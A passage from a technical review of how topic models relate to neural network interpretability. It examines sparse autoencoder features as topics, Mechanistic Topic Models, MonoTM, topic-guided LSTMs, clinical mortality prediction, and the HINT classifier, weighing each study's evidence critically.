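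The reconstruction resembles a topic model. LDA's word probabilities for a document are a weighted sum of topics, and Wa is a weighted sum of directions. Girrbach and Akata argue that the likeness goes further and derive the objective from a version of LDA that generates embeddings instead of words. Their continuous topic model produces an embedding as follows:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
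2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. This number plays the part of document length.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic using θ, a direction close to that topic's own direction, and a positive strength from a gamma distribution.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add random noise.

The strengths are an addition to LDA, which counts every word once. They are needed because embeddings vary in length as well as direction, and proportions that sum to one could not reproduce the differences in length.

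### From the topic model to the objective

The derivation needs three assumptions:

- **Many small contributions.** The expected number of contributions grows without limit while each one shrinks, so that their product approaches a finite number, κ.
- **Concentrated directions.** Every contribution from a topic points exactly along that topic's direction.
- **Independence.** Given the topic proportions, the total strengths of different topics are independent. The Poisson draw already ensures this in the process above.

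The argument then runs in five steps:

1. Add up the strengths of all contributions from topic k. In the limit, the total follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and a rate r that is the same for all topics.
2. Add these totals to get the document's overall strength, s, which follows a gamma distribution with shape κ. Each topic's share of s varies randomly around its proportion θₖ.
3. When κ is large, the shares barely differ from the proportions, so treat them as equal. The embedding is then x = sWθ plus noise.
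4. Write a = sθ and use Bayes' rule to find the most probable s and θ for a given embedding. This means minimizing ‖x − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + rs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ(1 − αₖ) log θₖ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and the αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution.
5. Set κ and every αₖ to 1, which removes both logarithmic terms. The strengths in a sum to s, so what remains is ‖x − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + r‖a‖₁.

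Multiplying by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's objective, with λ = 2σ²r. If the strengths for a document are 6, 3 and 1, the topic proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Does the derivation hold?

Step 3 requires a large κ, but step 5 sets it to 1. For a document with a true proportion of 0.7, the share in step 2 has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / (κ + 1)), which is about 0.01 when κ is 1,000 and 0.32 when κ is 1. With κ at 1, the strengths could therefore differ greatly from the proportions they are supposed to represent.

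We can avoid the conflict by looking for the most probable strengths a instead of the most probable s and θ. The two answers can differ because changing the variables moves the peak of a probability distribution. With K topics, if κ is K and every αₖ stays at 1, the strengths are independent and exponentially distributed, and their negative log probability is exactly r‖a‖₁ plus a constant. Girrbach and Akata's autoencoders had 3,072 features in the main comparison, so κ would be 3,072, which is large.

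Both versions still make an odd assumption about documents. If every αₖ is 1 and there are 3,072 topics, a typical document mixes all of them, and its largest topic has a share of only about 0.3 percent. LDA users normally choose smaller values, which favor documents with a few main topics. Girrbach and Akata note that values below 1 would do the same here, but the extra terms would return and the objective would no longer be a plain L1 penalty.

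The derivation also leads to the same objective for any model that adds up directions with independent, exponentially distributed strengths and Gaussian noise, whether or not the directions represent topics. For TopK autoencoders, Girrbach and Akata replace the assumption about strengths with a fixed number of active topics, because finding the exact solution would require searching through combinations of topics.

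Every version still differs from LDA in that the directions can have negative coordinates, although the strengths are never negative. One feature can therefore cancel part of another, which LDA's topics cannot do. The derivation makes it reasonable to look for topics among the features, but finding out whether they are topics requires examining the features themselves.

### Word lists for features

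The continuous topic model contains no vocabulary. To describe its features, Girrbach and Akata freeze the autoencoder, turn each document's strengths into proportions, and fit a separate table B of word probabilities. The probability of word w in a document is

0.3 · P₀(w) + 0.7 · Σ B(k, w) · θₖ, summed over features k,

where P₀ is the word's overall frequency. The P₀ term absorbs common words, so the features don't have to explain them. This formula is much like LDA's, but LDA learns the proportions and the word lists together. Here the proportions come from the autoencoder, and the word lists have no influence on them. Girrbach and Akata themselves call this step an interpretation layer and not part of the topic model.

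They then group features with similar word lists to get any number of topics they want, without retraining. They compared these topics with those from eight neural topic models on five text collections, using a language model as the judge. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruding word 54 percent of the time for their method, compared with 45 percent for the best neural topic model and 17 percent for guessing. With 500 topics, their method scored 40 percent and the best neural topic model scored 32 percent. The comparison did not include LDA or BERTopic.

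Checking topics against documents gave less encouraging results. For each document, the judge saw one active topic and one inactive topic and decided whether each was relevant. It called the active topic relevant only 38 percent of the time, though this was better than the best rival's 29 percent. Girrbach and Akata suggest that many active topics are too broad to match easily. They also acknowledge that a feature's strength doesn't always reflect its importance, and that embeddings record things besides subject matter, such as sentiment and document length.

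The method also works on images, with captions supplying the words. Girrbach and Akata used it to trace themes in 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints and found that domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and declined afterwards. They had a model caption each print and analyzed embeddings of the captions, because image embeddings represented complex themes in art poorly. The trend was therefore measured from the captions, and it could be wrong if the model describes older prints differently.

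### Counting features instead of words

Blei is among the researchers behind another approach. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, introduce Mechanistic Topic Models, which replace the words in a topic model with features of a language model. The LDA version works as follows:

1. Run each document through the language model Gemma 2 9B, and use an existing sparse autoencoder to find the features active on each token at layer 10.
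2. For each feature, count the tokens on which it is strongly active. "Strongly" means above the 80th percentile of the feature's nonzero activations on the autoencoder's training data.
3. Remove features that are too common or whose descriptions concern things like grammar, formatting or programming.
4. Fit ordinary LDA to the counts, as if each feature were a word.
5. Describe each topic by the descriptions of its highest-weighted features, which a language model had written earlier.

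If a feature described as "references to labor conditions" is strongly active on four tokens of a bill, the bill contains that "word" four times. The filtering in step 3 leaves about 8,750 of roughly 16,000 features, and Zheng and colleagues report that the models do poorly without it. So a person or a language model has to judge which features are suitable for topics before LDA is applied.

The advantage should be largest for texts whose subject isn't obvious from their words. In short Reddit comments, one topic combined features for disbelief, surprise and strangeness, which people can express in many ways. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", both LDA and the new model found a religious topic. The new model also found one on race and cultural identity, whereas LDA's other topics were general poetic themes.

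But the descriptions can be misleading. A topic in documents about the Armenian genocide included a feature described as "references to Azerbaijani cultural elements, particularly music and instruments". The description came from other texts and did not fit what the feature detected in these documents. Zheng and colleagues handled such cases by having a language model remove up to two out-of-place items from each topic's list, and did the same for the word-based models.

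### A language model as the judge

Coherence scores based on word counts can't compare a list of words with a list of phrases. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 read a document and choose which of two models' topics described it better. They tested eight models on eight document collections, with 100 comparisons for each pair of models, and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

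The judge saw each topic either as a list (words for LDA, feature descriptions for the new model) or as a one-sentence summary that a language model had written from that list. The table converts the Elo scores into the chance that the judge would prefer the feature-based version of LDA to ordinary LDA, where 50 percent means no preference.

| Collection | Lists | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 55% | 64% |
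| US bills | 25% | 59% |
| Wikipedia | 59% | 61% |
| Yelp reviews | 60% | 49% |
| News articles | 53% | 64% |
| Reddit comments | 84% | 74% |
| Poems | 63% | 52% |
| Short stories | 82% | 79% |

The feature-based version did best on Reddit comments and stories. It did worst on the lists for bills, where LDA's precise keywords described the documents better than phrases about legal texts. Across all three pairs of models, including versions of the Embedded Topic Model and BERTopic, the feature-based model won 42 of 48 comparisons.

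To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues had 68 people rank the models' topics for Wikipedia articles and poems. The people's scores correlated with the judge's, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. But the people's results seem to differ from the judge's on what makes the topics better. People shown lists would prefer the feature-based version to LDA 68 percent of the time for Wikipedia and 63 percent for poems. When people saw summaries, the two models' scores were equal for Wikipedia and four points apart for poems, so people would prefer each about half the time.

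On these two collections, people no longer preferred the features to LDA once a language model had summarized both. The features may have helped mainly because phrases are easier to read than ten separate words. A researcher could get the same benefit by asking a language model to summarize LDA's topics.

Other evidence suggests that the features sometimes find different topics, rather than just better descriptions of the same ones. Zheng and colleagues compared how strongly the two models' topics were present in each document. Over 70 percent of the feature-based topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an LDA topic on bills and Wikipedia, but almost none did on Reddit comments and poems. The topics that differ could still be wrong, but the judge's clear preference on Reddit comments makes it likely that many of the ones found there captured something real.

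The feature-based topics were also more stable. When the researchers fitted each model five times, the average distance between the matched lists on the five standard collections was 0.29 for the feature-based version and 0.45 for LDA. But they used the same autoencoder in every run and refitted only the topic model. A new autoencoder would have had partly different features, so the 0.29 leaves out one source of instability.

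### MonoTM: separate features for sorting and describing

Joh and Yu asked whether the features that are easiest to describe are also the best ones for estimating topic proportions. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of the documents under study, so the features reflected that collection rather than general text. A language model wrote a short label for each feature, based on documents that activated it strongly, moderately or not at all. A second language model used only this label to predict which of 60 documents activated the feature, when half of them did. They counted a feature as interpretable if the predictions had an F1 score of at least 0.8. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of actual activations that are found, and a perfect score is 1.

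Joh and Yu estimated topic proportions by fitting LDA to all the active features, using each feature's strength as its count. They set the number of topics to the number of categories in each collection, matched topics with categories one to one, and measured how well the two agreed.

| Model | Newsgroup posts (20 categories) | Research abstracts (7 fields) | Reuters news (47 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
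| LDA on words | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Best of five neural models | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| LDA on features | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

For the posts and abstracts, these figures are the share of documents in the right category. Features helped LDA greatly on the posts, a little on the abstracts and not at all on the Reuters stories. When rare Reuters labels counted as much as common ones, features were slightly ahead, at 0.21 to 0.20. The neural models that use embeddings used the same ones as the autoencoders, so better embeddings can't explain the features' lead over those models, but they may explain much of the lead over LDA on words. The figures for features are probably somewhat too high, because they are averages over twelve settings that Joh and Yu picked from a region where the method worked well.

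On the newsgroup posts, allowing 32 active features per document instead of 8 reduced the share of interpretable features from 35 to 14 percent but raised the agreement with the categories from 0.56 to 0.66. When Joh and Yu kept only interpretable features and fitted LDA again, the topic proportions generally became worse, and a stricter cutoff made them worse still. Features that nobody could label reliably therefore helped sort the documents.

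MonoTM, their proposed method, uses different sets of features to estimate topics and to describe them. It estimates the topic proportions from all the features, then holds them fixed while it measures how strongly each interpretable feature is associated with each topic. The reader sees the labels of the most strongly associated features. The two sets can come from different autoencoders, as they did when Joh and Yu compared ways of describing the same topics. In that case, the reader sees labels for features that were not used to calculate the proportions.

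Joh and Yu examined the hidden features, which are uninterpretable features that would otherwise have ranked among a topic's top 20. Many resembled a visible feature. In the research abstracts, for example, the feature "Rainwater harvesting for water resource management" failed the test, but "Rainwater harvesting for sustainable water management" passed, and the two were active in similar documents (cosine similarity of 0.73). Such close matches were not typical, though. The median similarity to the nearest visible feature was 0.42 for abstracts, 0.30 for posts and 0.17 for Reuters stories. In the Reuters stories, most of the hidden features seemed to concern the format of financial reports, judging by keywords in their labels.

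The labels can also cover very different shares of a topic. The five strongest labels held 55 percent of the probability of a topic about hockey, led by "NHL hockey game and player information". For a medical topic, five labels such as "Osteoporosis research, bone density, and skeletal health" held about 7 percent. Five labels would therefore show a reader most of what the hockey topic contains but only a few examples from the medical one, and lists of top words have a similar limitation.

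Joh and Yu compared descriptions of the same topics and gave examples, but they reported no human ratings. For a topic on miscellaneous politics, lists of words led to the name "Gun rights", while MonoTM's labels led to "American culture wars". For a topic about crude oil, a language model given 50 documents produced "Ecuador oil crisis", while MonoTM led to "OPEC oil market". MonoTM's broader names fit the categories better, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how often that happens.

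### What has become readable?

The methods attach words to quite different things:

| Method | What forms the topics | Where the description comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neural topic models | Hidden units trained to be topics | The model's own decoder |
| BERTopic | Clusters of document embeddings | Word counts in each cluster |
| Girrbach and Akata's method | Features of embeddings | A word table fitted afterwards |
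| Mechanistic Topic Models | Counts of a language model's features | Descriptions written by a language model from other texts |
| MonoTM | Features of embeddings | Labels that one language model wrote and another checked |

BERTopic makes a collection of documents readable by using a network to sort them, but its word lists would be equally readable if a person had sorted the documents. Girrbach and Akata's word lists are similar, because they show which words occur in documents where a feature is strong. They give little information about why the network computes that feature or how it uses it.

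The feature descriptions in Mechanistic Topic Models come closer to describing the network, since the features are directions in a language model's hidden states. Zheng and colleagues tested this connection by adding a topic's feature directions to the hidden states while the model wrote text. GPT-4o mini then chose the text most relevant to the topic from a set in which half the texts had been written with the directions added. For the LDA version, it chose one of those texts more than 84 percent of the time on every collection, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of the successes came from the strongest changes to the hidden states, which also made the text less natural.

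This result supports the idea that the topics correspond to something the network can use, but it does not show that the network relies on the same combination of features when it processes a document. Using all of a topic's features worked better than using only its top one, five or ten, which fits Girrbach and Akata's view that single features are parts of themes rather than separate controls.

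Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering concepts a researcher could not have named in advance than at acting on known ones. Simple classifiers detect known concepts better, and prompting is better at making a model write about them. Topic modeling is a discovery task, so these weaknesses matter little to a historian who wants to know what an archive contains, but they matter more to someone who hopes to use the topics to control or explain a language model.

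With MonoTM and Mechanistic Topic Models, the reader sees mainly descriptions written by a language model, and these can mislead. A description may not fit its feature, the feature may behave differently in the collection under study, and the features shown may leave out much of what determined the topic proportions. A reader who doubts a description has to check the documents that activate the feature.

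## Does the advantage last when both models do the same task?

Topic models and deep networks rarely do the same task, so comparing a topic with a hidden unit doesn't show how much accuracy people lose by choosing a topic model, or whether readable topics also explain a model's predictions. Several studies have given both kinds of model the same task, such as predicting the next word, a patient's death or a document's category.

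### A network that predicts topics instead of words

Zaheer, Ahmed and Smola designed Latent LSTM Allocation for sequences such as a person's web searches, where the number of possible next items is enormous. An LSTM reads the topics of the earlier items and predicts the topic of the next one, and the model then draws an item from that topic. The design takes one part from each of its parents:

| Model | Probability of the next word, w |
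|---|---|
| LDA | Σ p(w \| z) · p(z \| document), summed over topics z |
| Plain LSTM | p(w \| all earlier words) |
| Latent LSTM Allocation | Σ p(w \| z) · p(z \| all earlier topics), summed over topics z |

The LSTM takes topics as input, not words. If "tent" and "sleeping bag" both came from a camping topic, the model makes the same prediction after either search. This matters little when predicting what a shopper wants next, but much more in ordinary text, where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the exact word before it.

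The model also needs a much smaller output layer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 words, 1,000 topics and 500 hidden units, a plain LSTM needs a weight for every pair of hidden unit and word, or 100 million. Latent LSTM Allocation needs one for every pair of hidden unit and topic, or 500,000. Its topic table has 200 million entries, but most of them are zero. If the average word occurred in ten topics, only two million would be nonzero. The saving therefore depends on each word belonging to few topics.

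### Accuracy and evidence of interpretability

According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, the model compares favorably with several leading alternatives. All three of its designers also worked on the follow-up by Zheng and colleagues, which includes a direct comparison on Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 200,000 words. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely words, so lower is better. A plain LSTM with the same number of parameters had the lowest perplexity, 1,942. Zheng and colleagues countered that the LSTM takes a lot of computation to run, because the computation at each step grows with the vocabulary and not with the number of topics.

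A topic-based model's accuracy also depends on how it is fitted. On the search clicks of 500,000 users, a new algorithm reduced perplexity from the original algorithm's 2,430 to 1,464 for the same kind of model. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy in topic-based models may therefore come from a poor approximation during fitting.

In a 2018 course presentation on the model, Akshay Budhkar and Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla listed "a knob for interpretability and accuracy" as an advantage. This seems fair, since a model with more topics can make finer distinctions but gives people more lists to read.

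As evidence of interpretability, Zaheer and colleagues' 2017 paper includes a grouping of the vectors that the LSTM uses to represent topics. They reported that topics that appear close together in time also ended up close together in the grouping. In their 2019 paper, they drew the predictions as a graph, with an arrow from each topic to the topics most likely to follow it. In a model of search histories, some arrows sensibly connected camping gear with hiking, but others connected ice cream with painting, which they attributed to users who jump between baking and home improvement.

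A plain LSTM could make the same mistake without anyone noticing, so the graph is useful for finding errors. But the graph shows only how one topic leads to the next, while the LSTM's prediction depends on the whole sequence of earlier topics. Modeling that longer history is the reason for using an LSTM, so the graph leaves out much of what distinguishes the network from a simple table of transitions.

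Zaheer and colleagues responded by giving the model several LSTMs, each following its own theme. The new graphs were cleaner, with separate themes for desserts and the outdoors, and perplexity improved on both searches and Wikipedia. They compared ten LSTMs of 50 units each with a single LSTM of 500 units, so the gain did not come from a larger network. The evidence that people could understand the result was still a set of example graphs.

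### Language models with topics attached

Another family of models adds a topic model to help an LSTM that reads every word. TopicRNN, for example, sums two scores for each possible next word, one from the LSTM's hidden state and one from the document's topics, but leaves out the topic score for common words such as "the". If the LSTM contributes 4 to the score for "tax" and the topics contribute 0.5, a reader can trace the 0.5 to particular topics, but most of the score comes from the hidden state.

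Papers on these models reported that they predicted better than a plain LSTM. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (Zheng, Vafa and Blei, 2023) compared four of them with plain LSTMs of similar size on four text collections. The table shows the results for Associated Press news. The last column gives NPMI, the usual coherence score. LDA scored 0.125.

| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity of a comparable LSTM | Coherence of its topics |
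|---|---|---|---|
| TopicRNN | 56.6 | 56.5 | −0.330 |
| VRTM | 56.8 | 56.5 | No distinct topics |
| TDLM | 53.7 | 53.5 | 0.176 |
| rGBN-RNN | 52.6 | 51.9 | 0.047 |

The topics barely improved prediction. The main exception was rGBN-RNN on film reviews, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 66.6 for the LSTM, but it did much worse on the British National Corpus (97.7 against 88.8). Only TDLM produced topics about as coherent as LDA's, and only on two of the four collections. Coherence scores may be unreliable for neural models, but a score of −0.33 means that a topic's words rarely appear together.

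Most of the earlier papers compared their models with an LSTM that used only the current sentence as context. On the Associated Press news, that LSTM had a perplexity of 65.0, while one that also used the preceding sentences in the document had 56.5. Some papers also gave the topic model words that came after the one it was helping to predict.

To find out why topics didn't help, the researchers recorded the plain LSTM's hidden state after every 30 words, along with the topic proportions that TDLM gave the same document. They then trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict the proportions from the hidden state and tested it on new documents.

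The probe explained 62 percent of the variation in topic proportions for the Associated Press news and 35 to 40 percent for the other collections. It identified the document's largest topic 18 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 13 percent when it used hidden states from an untrained LSTM. The LSTM had therefore learned much of the topic information without being trained to predict topics.

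The choice between topics and hidden states is therefore partly a choice about how to represent the information, as in Freyaldenhoven's proof about averaged word embeddings. Information about a topic can be spread over all 600 hidden units, so nobody would find it by reading the units one at a time. The probe needs a topic model to define the topics it detects, and it can't show that the LSTM uses this information to predict words.

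These LSTMs were small, and each was trained on one collection. Zheng and colleagues expect transformers to capture topics even better without help. Current language models also predict text far more accurately than a 600-unit LSTM, so replacing a current model with one that sees only topics would probably reduce accuracy much more than replacing the LSTM.

### Predicting deaths from clinical notes

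When the task is narrower than predicting every word, a short list of topics might be enough. *Combining LSTM and Latent Topic Modeling for Mortality Prediction* tested this idea on the notes of 36,218 intensive care patients. The researchers grouped each patient's notes into 12-hour periods and predicted whether the patient would die in the hospital, within 30 days of discharge, or within a year.

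One model was an LSTM whose inputs were the shares of 50 LDA topics in each period. A joint model replaced LDA with 50 hidden units trained together with the LSTM. The researchers scored both by the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. The joint model did better by about 4 percent on average for deaths in the hospital, 2 percent for deaths within 30 days and 7 percent for deaths within a year. Patients who died also clustered more closely in plots of the hidden units' 50 values for each period than in plots of LDA's topic shares.

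The models that predicted better were much harder to interpret. One LDA topic included "insulin, gtt, blood, dm, hr, diabetes", which a nurse would recognize. The word list for one hidden unit began "evenign, tranversing, #dex, bronchusplan, ecxema", which is mostly typing errors.

The researchers tried two repairs:

- **Rebuilding the notes.** They added a decoder that had to reconstruct each period's words from the hidden units, hoping that words from the same notes would gather in the same unit. The lists contained more common words but were still full of errors and rare terms.
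- **Sparsity.** They added penalties to push most topic shares and most word weights to zero, as LDA tends to do. The lists were no easier to read. The penalty on the shares also made predictions worse, so the researchers switched it off in their final settings.

This is weaker evidence against hidden units than it looks, because the researchers ranked words by their network weights. A misspelling that occurs in three notes can have a huge weight but rarely affect a prediction. LDA's word probabilities, unlike network weights, favor frequent words. Sia and colleagues had a similar problem with word clusters and solved it by ranking words by frequency. The mortality researchers proposed correcting misspellings and removing very rare words, but left this for later work.

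LDA also had no access to the outcomes, so its lower accuracy is not necessarily a cost of topics in general.

### Readable inputs and an opaque predictor

The same study shows why readable topics may not explain a prediction. An older method, which served as its simplest baseline, averages a patient's topic shares and gives them to a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has weights of 4 for a topic about tubes, 1 for diabetes and −3 for mobility, and a patient's shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The risk score is

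4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.7.

A doctor can see that the notes about tubes raised the score by 2.0 and those about mobility lowered it by 0.6.

Only the differences between the weights in this explanation are meaningful, because topic shares sum to one. Weights of 14, 11 and 7 with a constant of −10 would give each patient the same score as before, although the weight for diabetes would be 11 instead of 1. The doctor can therefore say that notes about tubes indicate more risk than notes about diabetes, but not that notes about diabetes raise the risk by themselves.

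The LSTM uses the same topics, but its prediction can't be broken down into such a sum. The median patient has 13 periods, or 650 topic shares. Each share is as readable as before, but they all pass through 128 hidden units, and the effect of a share on the first day depends on everything that follows. The researchers had good reason to prefer the LSTM because its accuracy fell less over long hospital stays. But a doctor who asked why it predicted a death would get a list of readable inputs and no account of how the network combined them.

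Latent LSTM Allocation has the same limitation, because its predictions also come from an LSTM.

### A classifier that explains itself through topics

Yan, He and Gui (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, tried to make topics part of the explanation. Their classifier, HINT, sorts documents by category and works as follows:

1. An LSTM reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into a context vector.
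2. A separate network gives each sentence a set of topic proportions.
3. The model compares the topic proportions of every pair of sentences and turns the similarities into weights.
4. It updates each sentence's context vector with a weighted sum of all the context vectors, so sentences on similar topics influence one another most.
5. It averages the updated vectors and predicts the document's category.

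For a film review, HINT can show that the sentences about the actors were negative and those about the soundtrack were positive. The topic proportions identify the subject, and the classifier predicts the sentiment from the context vector.

HINT was more accurate than every model Yan and colleagues compared it with, including BERT, an early pretrained transformer. The table shows the percentage of documents each model put in the right category.

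| Model | Film reviews | Health care reviews | *Guardian* news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.30 | 97.10 | 93.57 |
| BERT | 87.59 | 97.52 | 94.28 |
| Scholar, which predicts from topics | 86.10 | 96.87 | 93.97 |
| HINT | 89.11 | 98.42 | 95.38 |

Scholar, the neural topic model from the stability tests, was trained here with the category labels. It was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the LSTM on film reviews and 0.2 points less accurate on health care reviews, but more accurate on news. When sorting documents into two to five broad categories, a predictor that relies on topics can therefore be nearly as accurate as one that processes every word in order.

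Yan and colleagues also asked three people with master's degrees in computer science to rate explanations of 100 predictions on a scale of 1 to 5. Both rival methods explain a prediction by highlighting important words, and one also highlights important sentences.

| Method | Can a person predict the label from the explanation? | Does it fit the model's prediction? | Does it convey the key information? |
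|---|---|---|---|
| HAN (words and sentences) | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.79 |
| VMASK (words) | 4.13 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| HINT | 4.37 | 4.28 | 4.11 |

HINT was rated highest on every question, but its lead over VMASK was less than a quarter of a point, and the raters agreed with each other only modestly (kappa of 0.37). They also couldn't see how the model reached its prediction, so a plausible explanation of the review could get a high rating for fit even if the model had relied on something else.

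A more informative test is to remove the words a model marks as most important and measure how much its accuracy falls. When Yan and colleagues did this with film reviews, removing HINT's top 60 words lowered HINT's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, while removing VMASK's top 60 lowered VMASK's by 2.3. The words HINT picks out therefore do affect its predictions, although they include "screenwriter" and "comedies", which carry no obvious opinion.

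The topics themselves seem to matter much less. Yan and colleagues removed the steps in which topic similarities determine how sentences influence one another. Accuracy fell from 89.11 to 89.00 percent on film reviews, from 98.52 to 98.41 on health care reviews and from 95.37 to 94.87 on news. The topic network may still have shaped the context vectors, because the two were trained together. But the context vectors, which are ordinary hidden states, evidently contain nearly everything the classifier needs. A more direct test would change a sentence's topic proportions, keep its context vector fixed and measure how often the predicted category changes.
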